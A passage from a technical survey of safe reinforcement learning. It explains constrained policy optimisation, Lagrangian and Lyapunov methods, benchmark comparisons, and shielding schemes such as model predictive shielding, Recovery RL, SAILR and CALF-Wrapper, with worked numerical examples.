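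Solving this exactly for a neural network is impractical, so CPO approximates it. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, g the gradient of the reward, b the gradient of the cost, and c = J_C − d the current excess over the limit. CPO then solves

maximise g·Δ, subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δ·HΔ ≤ δ.

The reward and cost are now linear in Δ. The matrix H describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes with each parameter, and δ sets the size of the trust region.

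Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g = (1, 1), b = (2, 0), H equal to the identity matrix and δ = 0.5. A step can then have a length of at most 1, and only the first parameter affects the cost. With a cost limit of 25, the step depends on the current cost as follows:

| Current cost | Step Δ | Predicted cost | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | (0.71, 0.71) | 24.4 | none |
| 24 | (0.50, 0.87) | 25 | turns the step towards the harmless parameter |
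| 28 | (−1, 0) | 26 | no step reaches the limit, so CPO only reduces cost |

The last row is a recovery step. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that CPO's problem has a solution only if the trust region contains a policy that meets the limit. Otherwise CPO takes the recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows. After computing any step, CPO runs a line search, which shortens the step until estimates from the same batch of data satisfy the conditions.

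CPO does contain a Lagrange multiplier. Its ordinary step has the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν weights cost against reward, as λ does in PPO-Lagrangian. But CPO recalculates ν at every update. In the example, ν is 0 at a cost of 23 and about 0.21 at a cost of 24, whatever happened earlier in training. So ν cannot build up over a long run of violations and then stay too high.

### Where violations get through

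CPO estimates the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited. A changed policy visits other states, possibly more dangerous ones. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error even for an exact solution of the problem before linearisation:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140. If no step costs more than 1, the total discounted cost can never be above 100, so in this case the guarantee excludes nothing.

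The linear approximation of the cost adds more error, and so does estimating g, b and J_C from a limited batch. The line search uses the same batch, so it cannot detect that the batch is unrepresentative. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, add that the limit does not affect CPO's steps until the policy is close to it. In the table, the policy at a cost of 23 takes a full step toward the limit and crosses it if its cost estimate is slightly too low.

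Achiam and colleagues created a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. In their tests, this made up for almost all of the approximation error.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared its algorithm, CPO, with a Lagrangian method that used the same kind of trust region, on tasks that involved running in circles or collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost near the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overcorrected or undercorrected. The ant trained with the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run, and its cost then spiked before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but substantially reduced its return.

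Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the opposite on Safety Gym. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO stayed closer to the constraint limit than CPO, which often exceeded it because of approximation errors. Since the Lagrangian methods were also simpler and took less compute, PPO-Lagrangian became the standard baseline.

### Lyapunov methods, C-TRPO and CRPO

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the limit on an episode's total expected cost into a condition on every state. They start from a policy that already meets the limit. Suppose its expected cost is 6 over 20 steps and the limit is 10. The spare 4 units allow an extra 0.2 per step. Each state then gets an allowance, which is the starting policy's expected future cost from there plus 0.2 for each remaining step. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state, its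 expected immediate cost plus the expected allowance of the next state is no more than the current allowance. Adding up these conditions over an episode shows that the total expected cost is at most 10. The allowance is a Lyapunov function, a tool control engineers use to prove that a system stays stable.

A robot with continuous actions has infinitely many such conditions. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, handle them by adjusting either the policy network's parameters or each action. CPO without its line search is a special case of the parameter version. The action version resembles a fallback scheme, except that a layer of the policy network corrects the action and no second controller takes over. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, construct a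 condition for each state from the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come. These conditions take less computation but are stricter than the original limit, so the final policy may have a lower return.

C-TRPO, by Milosevic and colleagues, keeps the trust region but changes the measure of distance between policies. An extra term makes a given rise in predicted cost count as a longer move when the policy is closer to the cost limit. With their recommended settings, a rise of 1 adds about 0.05 to the distance when the policy is 10 units below the limit, and about 0.31 when it is 2 below. Any policy predicted to exceed the limit is infinitely far away. In theory, a policy that starts safe stays safe, but the practical algorithm has to estimate costs and sometimes crosses the limit. It then minimises cost alone until the cost is below 80% of the limit (20 when the limit is 25),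 so that the policy doesn't hover at the limit.

CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, has no multiplier. Each training update aims only to improve the reward if the estimated cost is within the limit, and only to reduce the cost otherwise. Unlike in a fallback scheme, both kinds of update change the same policy, and the alternation stops when training ends, so the deployed robot has one controller and no switching rule.

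### Recent results

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran twelve methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. The table compares PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and C-TRPO on seven of those tasks. Each cell gives the return, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,043 (18.0) |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,213 (18.3) | 5,451 (15.9) |
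| Hopper, speed limit | 607 (22.6) | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,597 (23.2) |
| CarButton | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.65 (34.8) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.7 (27.4) | 23.1 (28.3) |
| PointButton | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) | 6.5 (28.9) |
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) | 19.3 (24.8) |

PPO-Lagrangian still had a lower cost than CPO on all four navigation tasks, which most resemble the original Safety Gym. This result did not hold on the speed-limit tasks, where CPO was well below the limit on Ant and Humanoid while losing only about 3% of the return. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian's return was little more than a third of CPO's.

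The new method, CSPO, stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks. It is itself a Lagrangian method, with an added correction that applies only while the agent is over the limit. The correction is weaker where a small change in the policy would change the cost a lot. Belouadah and colleagues used one correction strength for speed-limit tasks and another for navigation tasks.

PPO-Lagrangian does worse in other recent papers. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it oscillated heavily and often exceeded the limit of 25 during training. In *SteinGate* (2026), the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO had larger violations than a PPO version of Sauté RL, and standard CPO also spent long periods close to or above the limit. Each of these papers introduces a competing method, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a baseline.

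CRAX does not promote a method of its own, which makes its results more useful here, though they do not include CPO. It has eight tasks, each at three levels, for a total of 24 tests. A method wins a test if it has the highest return among the methods with a cost below 25.

| Method | Tests with a cost below 25 | Tests won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
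| PPO with a PID multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| PPO with Sauté RL | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 |

P3O penalises only the excess over the limit, with a weight that grows while the violation lasts. FOCOPS is related to CPO but takes less computation, and it also learns a multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably but often had low returns. On the hardest version of Point Goal its return was 7.0, while P3O reached 56.0 within the limit. On the hardest version of a walking task, PPO-Lagrangian counted as safe with a cost of 1.4, but its return was 0.0.

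### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Some of these results depend on the strict cost threshold of 25. FOCOPS had the highest return on the easiest Point Goal, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with 34.3. The PID version's five failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5. A threshold slightly above 26.5 would have given it a perfect record, ahead of PPO-Lagrangian's 23 out of 24 at the current threshold. These small excesses also get the same label as ordinary PPO's cost of 461 on the hardest Point Push.

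An agent can have a low average cost and still be unsafe often. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which is about hard constraints that an agent should never break, therefore reports the share of safe episodes alongside average cost. PPO-Lagrangian had a lower average cost on Hopper's speed-limit task than on Car Circle (2.9 compared with 22), but a smaller share of its Hopper episodes were safe (58% compared with 86%). If safe episodes had zero cost, the unsafe ones averaged about 7 on Hopper and 157 on Car Circle.

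In the same results, the ranking of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reverses on navigation. On CarGoal, 82% of CPO's episodes were safe, compared with 45% of PPO-Lagrangian's, and CPO's average cost was 13, compared with 54. However, CPO had a negative return on five of the seven tasks, so much of its safety came from not doing the task.

Measuring the share of episodes that exceed the limit also disadvantages any method that uses its whole budget, since an agent can meet an average limit and still exceed it in many episodes. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses such a measure and reports violation rates below 0.5% on CarGoal and DoggoGoal, with returns close to the best baseline's. PPO-Lagrangian would need a stricter training limit to compete on this measure.

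The choice of checkpoint matters most for methods that oscillate. The courier from the earlier example ends in a cycle of one short trip and three long ones. If its engineers test the last policy, they get either a return of 10 at four times the cost limit or a return of 4 at no cost, depending on when training stopped. If they keep the best safe checkpoint, they always get a return of 4. If they average over the end of training, they get a return of 5.5 at the cost limit of 0.25. This is the best possible result, but no single saved policy achieves it.

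Tomilin and colleagues evaluated the final policy over 128 episodes. Belouadah and colleagues averaged over the last 100 rounds of training, so some of the costs close to 25 in their table could come from policies whose cost alternated between above and below 25. They also used an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This steadies the estimate of return but can remove the runs in which safety failed.

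The safety of a final policy is a poor guide to how safe training was. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Milosevic and colleagues found that TRPO-Lagrangian was safe at the end but had accumulated notably more excess cost during training than the other safe methods. C-TRPO had a similar return with less excess cost, and P3O had the least of all. In CRAX, by contrast, P3O had the most excess cost on nearly every task at the easiest level. The two versions of P3O probably differ in how the penalty starts. In CRAX, the penalty weight starts at 0.01 and has to grow, whereas Milosevic and colleagues describe it as a value the designer sets.

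Tuning a setting unrelated to safety can change the ranking. PPO's clipping setting, which limits how much each update can change the policy, was 0.3 in the main CRAX comparison. In a separate test on the easiest Point Push, lowering it to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25.3 to 81.2, with the cost still just below 25. FOCOPS, which doesn't use clipping, reached at most 71.2 under any setting that Tomilin and colleagues tried. PPO-Lagrangian's low returns in the main comparison may therefore be largely due to one default value.

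The multiplier's learning rate mattered less. Values of 3, 10 and 30 gave returns between 23.7 and 39.4 on the same task, with costs within 0.2 of the limit. The runs lasted 500 million steps, long enough for early overshoot to settle, so the learning rate may matter more in shorter runs.

Many published differences are also smaller than the variation between seeds. Tomilin and colleagues repeated the easiest level with 20 seeds and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final scores. The intervals averaged about ±40% of the mean with three seeds and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to have such similar scores that the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

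## How fallback schemes decide when to switch, and what switching costs

All the methods in those benchmarks train one policy to earn reward and stay safe. A fallback scheme instead relies on its switching rule, which must switch often enough to prevent accidents but not so often that the robot can't do its job.

Such schemes are often called shields. In the classical form, as Goodall and Belardinelli explain in *RECREG* (2026), engineers compute the shield in advance from a formal safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The computation marks the unsafe states, then works backwards, marking any state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. For example, if a robot needs two squares to stop from full speed, the computation marks the state in which it is moving at full speed one square from a wall, because even braking ends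 in a collision. In operation, the shield blocks any action that might lead to a marked state. This gives a strong guarantee, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. The rules below avoid this growth by examining only the robot's current situation.

### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) tests each proposed action by simulation. The method needs a backup policy, an exact model of how the robot moves, and accurate sensing of obstacles. It also needs an invariant set, which is a set of states in which the backup policy provably keeps the robot safe forever. For the cup robot, this could be every position in which it stands still and touches nothing.

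1. The task policy proposes an action, and the shield simulates it for one step.
2. From the state this leads to, the shield simulates the backup for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, the real robot carries out the task policy's action.
4. If the simulated robot hits something, or the N steps run out, the real robot carries out the backup's action.

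Suppose the cup robot drives at 1 metre per second, needs half a metre to stop, and chooses an action every tenth of a second. With the vase 65 cm ahead, one more step at full speed leaves 55 cm, so the shield allows it. Another such step would leave 45 cm, so the robot brakes. If it kept braking, it would stop 5 cm from the vase. But the task policy proposes a new action at every step, and it regains control as soon as the shield allows one, such as a turn towards open floor.

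Bastani proves that the robot stays safe if it starts in the invariant set, by showing that the backup can always recover from the robot's current state. If the shield allows an action, the simulation has just confirmed that the backup can recover from the next state. If the shield rejects the action, the backup takes the next step of a recovery that an earlier simulation completed. The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, so it applies to untrained networks as well as trained ones.

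The backup has two parts. An equilibrium policy holds the robot in a state where it can rest safely, such as standing upright for a walking robot or hovering for a drone. A recovery policy is meant to bring the robot into such a state. Only the equilibrium policy needs a verified safe set. The recovery policy can be an unverified neural network, because the shield simulates it before relying on it.

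### Recovery RL

Some robots have no exact model, especially if they see the world only through a camera. For these, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, replace the simulation with a safety critic. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after action a in state s:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × (expected Q_risk at the next step).

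Here c is 1 if s violates the constraint, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. If the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold ε, a recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy is also learned, by minimizing Q_risk.

Recovery RL needs recorded violations before the task policy starts to learn, because its critic can't learn what leads to a collision without examples of collisions. The recordings don't have to show the agent doing its task. In the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected them by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm pulls one block from among others without toppling them, the standard data set had 20,000 steps. The method still worked well with 1,000 steps, but much worse with fewer. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning from new experience once the task policy starts to learn.

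Recovery RL doesn't need an exact model or a verified safe set, but it offers no formal guarantee for a learned critic and has no second test to catch an action the critic misjudges.

### SAILR

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the proposed action with what the backup would do. Let Q_C(s, a) be the estimated risk of taking action a and then letting the backup take over, and Q_C(s, μ) the risk if the backup μ acts immediately. Their method, SAILR, overrides the task policy when

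Q_C(s, a) − Q_C(s, μ) > η.

The difference is the advantage function from ordinary reinforcement learning, with cost in place of reward. The table compares this rule with a fixed risk threshold, assuming both use the same risk estimates.

| Situation | Risk after the proposed action | Risk if the backup acts now | Threshold rule, ε = 0.1 | SAILR, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.02 | 0.01 | allow | allow |
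| Heading for the vase | 0.30 | 0.02 | override | override |
| Speeding up slightly near a wall | 0.09 | 0.01 | allow | override |
| Skidding on a wet floor | 0.50 | 0.48 | override | allow |

In the last row, switching to the backup hardly helps. Wagener and colleagues criticise rules based on total risk, including Recovery RL's, for being too cautious in such states. Their own rule does not override the agent there, so the agent can explore.

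SAILR's backup only has to be safe from the start state, whereas model predictive shielding has to confirm at every step that the robot can return to a verified set. This is because a policy's total risk equals the backup's risk from the start plus the discounted sum of the extra risk that each later action adds compared with the backup. The rule caps that extra risk at η per step, so the sum is at most η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.0001, the agent's chance of failure is at most one percentage point higher than the backup's. At the same γ, the table's η of 0.05 would give a bound of 5, which does not restrict a probability, so the guarantee is useful only if η is close to zero.

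The method also needs an estimate of the backup's risk, from a critic or from simulating the backup on a model. The cap still holds if the estimate is too high, but if it is too low by the equivalent of σ per step, the cap rises to (σ + η)/(1 − γ).

### What the task policy learns from an override

Suppose the task policy tries to steer the cup robot into the vase and the backup policy brakes instead. If the training data records only the braking, the task policy learns nothing about the action it proposed and may propose it again. Recovery RL solves this by relabelling, which means recording the proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action. Steering at the vase then appears to result in standing still with little reward. Without relabelling, the agent in the block task rarely succeeded.

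The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic learn from the executed action. A good reason to do so is that the record of the executed action, unlike the relabelled record, remains true if engineers later remove the backup. Dynamic model predictive shielding, a later version of Bastani's method, stores both the rejected proposal, with a large penalty, and the executed action, with its real outcome.

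Goodall and Belardinelli argue that relabelling alone can leave the task policy stuck proposing dangerous actions, because the switching rule may let some through early in training and these may earn a high reward. Their method, RECREG, gives rejected actions a value of zero. They prove that the task policy then learns the best behaviour among the permitted actions, provided the problem is small enough to store in a table and rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, a rejected action worth zero could look better than a permitted one.

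SAILR treats an override as the end of the episode. The real robot continues under the backup, but the task policy's training data stops there, with a final reward of −1. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a crash ends the episode with no further reward, so an override is worse for the task policy than a crash. This leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, without a constraint or a multiplier, that any standard algorithm can work on. The policy learns to avoid overrides, which is meant to make it safe to run without the backup.

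This works only if the rule permits at least one action in every state. Otherwise the best policy might collect rewards on the way to a state with no permitted action and accept the −1 at the end. SAILR's rule always permits an action, because the least risky action is never riskier than the backup's, but a simpler rule may not. When Wagener and colleagues used a rule based only on the predicted height of part of a simulated robot, training was free of violations but the final policy was consistently unsafe without the backup, probably because some states had no permitted action.

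### SAILR's theorem and the courier

The theorem compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π*, for instance the best one that meets a cost limit. Let P be the discounted probability that π* would trigger an override, and let e be the optimisation error, the amount by which π̂ falls short of the best possible score in the problem with the −1 penalties. Then

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + e,

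J_C(π̂) ≤ (the backup's estimated risk from the start state) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + e.

J_C is here the discounted probability of entering an unsafe state, and π̂ runs without the backup.

The first line follows from a bound on the loss from an override. With rewards of at most 1 per step, an episode's return is at most 1/(1 − γ). An override reduces π*'s return by at most that much and adds a penalty of 1, so overrides lower its score by at most P × (1 + 1/(1 − γ)), which is no more than 2P/(1 − γ). The trained policy scores within e of the best policy in the penalised problem, and its real return is at least as high as its penalised score.

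For the second line, every override lowers the score by a full point, a loss that some permitted action would have avoided. A policy within e of the best score therefore triggers overrides with probability at most e. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as it would with the backup in place.

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If π* would trigger an override with probability P = 0.01, π̂ loses at most 2, apart from the optimisation error. If P is 0.5, the bound is 100, so it rules out no possible loss. Switching therefore loses little return when good behaviour rarely needs an action that the rule blocks. The theorem does not require the backup to earn any reward.

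The courier does need the blocked action to perform well, because its best policy under the average cost limit takes the short route on a quarter of its trips. The short route always has a cost of 1, and the backup takes the long route, which has no cost. If the threshold, ε or η, is below 1, the rule always blocks the short route, and the courier earns 4 per trip instead of an average of 5.5. If the threshold is 1, the rule never blocks the short route, and a courier trained to maximize reward earns 10 per trip at four times the cost limit. No threshold gives 5.5, because the rule applies to each trip separately, while the limit applies to the average over many trips.

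The reasoning behind the theorem bounds this loss. Dividing the courier's rewards by 10 puts them between 0 and 1, so an override can reduce the reward by at most 1 and add a penalty of at most 1. The best policy triggers an override on a quarter of its trips, so the loss is at most 0.5, or 5 in the original units, compared with an actual loss of 1.5.

A switch that let a random quarter of the short-route proposals through would bring the return back to 5.5, but it would leave anyone on the short route unprotected on those trips. If the owner can't accept damage on any trip, 4 is the best possible return, and the switch doesn't lower it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves more generally that a task policy that learns behind a safety filter, without taking the filter into account, can eventually perform as well as if it had been trained with the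 safety constraints in mind. Switching therefore need not hold back learning. The courier still loses 1.5 compared with the average limit, because the switch enforces a stricter requirement.

### Switching too late, or on a wrong estimate

Discounting can make a critic trigger the switch too late. Suppose γ_risk is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, and a heavy robot takes 15 steps to stop. An action that makes a collision in 15 steps unavoidable has a Q_risk of 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.035, so the rule allows it. The estimate first exceeds 0.1 when the collision is 10 steps away, and by then no recovery policy can prevent it. With γ_risk = 0.95, the same action would have a Q_risk of about 0.46 and trigger an override in time.

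Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. They consider this encouraging because the critic had at least detected the danger, so the robot could have called a human supervisor instead. It is less encouraging for a robot without a supervisor, because either the switch came too late or the recovery policy was too weak, and a better task policy would not directly fix either problem. In the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did much better than one that only followed the critic, perhaps because planning compensated for some of the critic's errors.

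Model predictive shielding has the same weakness if its model is wrong. If the floor is wet and the robot needs 70 cm to stop instead of 50, the shield will approve actions that end in a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses this by learning the model and its uncertainty from experience. The shield then predicts a region that should contain the robot at each future step. It allows an action only if every region lies within the safe set and the last one lies within the invariant set. Where data is scarce, the regions are larger, so the shield allows fewer actions.

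This removes the need for a known model, but engineers still have to supply a backup controller and a verified invariant set. Some violations also occurred early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate. Small risks add up over an episode, so a tolerance of 0.0001 per step guarantees a 90% chance that a 1,000-step episode has no violation.

Proofs for learned models can also require unrealistic amounts of data. One version of RECREG estimates transition probabilities by counting. Suppose the total risk per episode is capped at 0.05, spread evenly over 100 steps, and danger becomes apparent within 10 steps. The allowed error is then below 0.0005, and the number of visits the theorem requires to each state-action pair is on the order of (10/0.0005)², or 400 million, multiplied by the number of states and a logarithmic factor. No robot will collect that much experience,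 so the guarantee hardly applies to real training runs.

### Switching too often

A weak backup makes a shield overcautious even if every estimate is right. In the extreme case Bastani describes, the backup can hold the robot still at an equilibrium but cannot bring a moving robot back to it. Every movement then fails the test, so the robot never leaves its starting position. Goodall and Belardinelli came close to this when they tested their shield with a learned model on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The verified safe set was so small that the shield intervened at every step, leaving the backup in control throughout. The robot had a perfect safety record and collected the full reward for staying upright.

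A critic can cause unnecessary overrides by attributing later risks to the present action. Recovery RL's critic estimates the chance of a violation if the current mixture of task policy and recovery policy continues. Suppose that after some action this chance is 15%, because the task policy tends to take risks later, but would be 1% if a backup took over immediately. With a threshold of ε = 0.1, Recovery RL blocks the action. RECREG allows it because its critic evaluates only the backup, and later overrides can address the task policy's later risks.

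Splitting a risk budget evenly over an episode is also more cautious than necessary. RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, instead keeps a running budget and at each step subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation. Subtracting the entire future risk each time would count the same danger repeatedly.

Shields can also be too cautious because of when they test the backup. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that these methods judge an action by whether the backup manoeuvre would be safe, even when carrying on would be safe too. In one of their examples, a car is driving in a clear lane, and its backup is to move to an empty lane two lanes over. Another vehicle is in the lane between them. Model predictive shielding checks only whether the backup would work after one more step of normal driving. If it wouldn't, the car changes lanes while it still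 can, although driving straight on would have been safe.

Gatekeeper, which Kim and colleagues compare with Bastani's model predictive shielding, tries many switching times. It simulates following the task policy for up to several seconds and then the backup policy, and looks for the longest delay that keeps the whole trajectory safe and ends in the invariant set. If such a delay exists, the task policy stays in control, and the robot stores the switching time as a deadline, which a later check can extend. Model predictive shielding is the special case with a single switching time, one step ahead, so gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more.

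In a second example, a robot has to get down a corridor that a fast-moving obstacle repeatedly sweeps from end to end. The backup drives the robot into a recess in the wall. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating to the recess and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once, left when gatekeeper found a later switching time that was safe, and reached the goal. But gatekeeper had to simulate up to ten seconds of normal driving, so the model has to predict the obstacle's movements that far ahead. A long simulation with a poor model could be less safe than a short one. If the engineers shorten the search or try very few switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

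### Planning a useful recovery

Even a timely override can be wasteful, because a typical backup has no information about the task. It brakes in front of the vase when it could drive round it. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting loss recovery regret. In a state s where the backup acts, the loss is

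V*(s) − Q*(s, backup's action),

the best return available from s minus the best return still available after the backup's action. Recovery regret is the average of this loss over the states the agent visits, counting zero wherever the task policy stays in control. More training doesn't necessarily reduce it. In several of Banerjee and colleagues' tests, the task policy learned to head more directly for the goal, ran into the same obstacles and triggered the shield more often.

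Their remedy is to plan the recovery. When the task policy's action fails the test, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where Q is the task policy's own estimate of future return. Every state in the plan must be one from which the ordinary backup could still recover. The robot carries out the first action and then tests the task policy's next proposal as usual. If the planner finds nothing, the ordinary backup takes over, so the safety proof still holds. For the cup robot, the Q-function makes a plan that passes the vase on the side nearer the table score higher, even if the table is too far away for the plan to reach.

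Banerjee and colleagues prove that with unlimited search the recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the plan length, which is slow for short plans. Their experiments used n = 5, and with γ = 0.99, for example, γ⁵ is still 0.95. The practical benefit must therefore come largely from the Q-function. Early in training, when the Q-function's estimates were poor, the robot got through the first obstacle and then wandered or became stuck. The planner also needs a perfect deterministic model. It took 0.4 seconds per step, enough time for the cup robot to travel 40 cm at full speed, although the code was unoptimised and ran on one processor core.

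### A task policy that is unsafe alone

Overrides can also keep a task policy from learning to be safe. With relabelling, if the recovery policy steers the robot round the vase every time, the task policy learns that driving at the vase is a good way to reach the table. In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments with a learned model, the shielded robot had stopped violating its constraints by the end of training, but the task policy was still unsafe without the shield.

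This matters only if the backup won't be available for as long as the robot is in use, for example because it depends on a powerful planning computer or a person with an off switch who is present only during training. The penalties in SAILR and dynamic model predictive shielding both train the task policy to avoid overrides. SAILR's theorem covers the case in which the backup has been removed, but only if the optimisation error is small, and that error usually can't be measured for a neural network.

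Engineers can also withdraw the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that agents had become too reliant on the shield by the time it was suddenly switched off. They remembered some good decisions but still had to learn to avoid certain unsafe actions. The paper proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent occasionally carries out a forbidden action and receives the negative reward. The agent then learns from real violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but defeats much of the purpose of a shield on a physical robot.

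## Return and safety in direct comparisons of the two approaches

Researchers who design a fallback scheme often test it against a Lagrangian baseline on the same tasks. These tests are the most direct evidence on how the two approaches compare, but they measure different things. Malaniya and colleagues counted how often a system reached its goal. Goodall and Belardinelli measured the share of safe episodes at the end of training. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted successes and violations during training.

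### Reaching a goal when a working controller already exists

CALF-Wrapper, which Malaniya and colleagues presented in November 2026, switches between a trained task policy and a fallback that reliably reaches the goal, though perhaps slowly or wastefully. It chooses between them using the critic learned during the task policy's training.

At the start of an episode, the wrapper stores the critic's estimate. Whenever the estimate has risen above the stored value by a set margin, the task policy acts and the new estimate replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the wrapper lets the task policy act with a probability that shrinks at every step, and the fallback acts the rest of the time. At the goal, the fallback always acts.

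The fallback must eventually take over permanently. If the critic's estimate starts at −100, can never exceed 0 and must rise by at least 5 each time, it can rise at most 20 times. The random exceptions also stop. From then on, the system behaves as the fallback alone would, so it reaches the goal.

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks: holding a pendulum upright, swinging up a pole on a cart, steering an underwater vehicle to an opening at the surface, and driving a robot to a goal with an optional detour to a moving treasure. For the Lagrangian baselines, they assigned a cost of 1 to each episode that failed to reach the goal and set the limit at 0.05, which requires success in at least 95% of episodes. They used PPO-Lagrangian on the pendulum and cart tasks and TD3-Lagrangian on the other two, because the policies for those tasks had been trained with PPO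 and TD3, respectively.

The comparison used three saved versions of each task policy, with low, medium and high returns, and 100 trials of each version. The Lagrangian policies came from the corresponding stages of their own training. Because the stages depend on observed return, the results don't compare the methods after equal amounts of training.

The main comparison uses a setting called Guarded, in which the chance that the task policy acts as a random exception falls over a 1,000-step episode. It starts at 100% and drops to about 37% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500. The table gives average returns on three of the tasks.

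| Task | Stage | Fallback alone | Guarded | Lagrangian | Lagrangian trials that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | low | −373 | −376 | −1,148 | 0% |
| Pendulum | middle | −373 | −258 | −360 | 70% |
| Pendulum | high | −373 | −203 | −274 | 100% |
| Cart and pole | low | −763 | −614 | −1,119 | 97% |
| Cart and pole | middle | −763 | −464 | −874 | 96% |
| Cart and pole | high | −763 | −481 | −557 | 100% |
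| Underwater vehicle | low | −660 | −1,889 | −6,460 | 1% |
| Underwater vehicle | middle | −660 | −1,293 | −995 | 100% |
| Underwater vehicle | high | −660 | −498 | −577 | 100% |

On the treasure task, the Lagrangian policies reached the goal in 79%, 95% and 99% of trials. Guarded reached the goal in every trial on every task at every stage, but so did the fallback alone, because the study starts with a fallback that works. The goal-reaching rates therefore mainly confirm that the wrapper, at this setting, does not stop a good controller from reaching the goal. The returns are more informative because they show what the learned policy adds.

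A high-return task policy adds a lot to Guarded's return. With one, Guarded earned more than both the fallback alone and the Lagrangian policy on all four tasks. On the three tasks in the table, the task policy supplied only about one action in six at this stage.

With a poor task policy, the wrapper can score lower than the fallback alone. The underwater fallback steers straight for the opening, through a contaminated zone where every step loses 5 units of reward, and scores −660. Adding the low-return task policy lowered the score to −1,889. At the middle stage, Guarded also scored lower than the Lagrangian policy on this task and on the treasure task.

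The contaminated zone is the closest thing in these tasks to a safety constraint, but Malaniya and colleagues included it in the reward. Neither method limits the time the vehicle spends there, so the goal-reaching rates do not measure safety.

At the middle stage, the Lagrangian policies met their own 95% requirement on three of the four tasks, whereas the ordinary PPO and TD3 policies reached the goal in 0%, 90%, 1% and 3% of trials. At the high stage, PPO-Lagrangian also had a higher return than ordinary PPO on both of its tasks (−274 compared with −341 on the pendulum, for example). The rewards in these tasks mostly favour reaching the goal, so the cost signal reinforces the reward and the agent has little return to give up. Tasks that reward dangerous behaviour would be a harder test of a cost limit.

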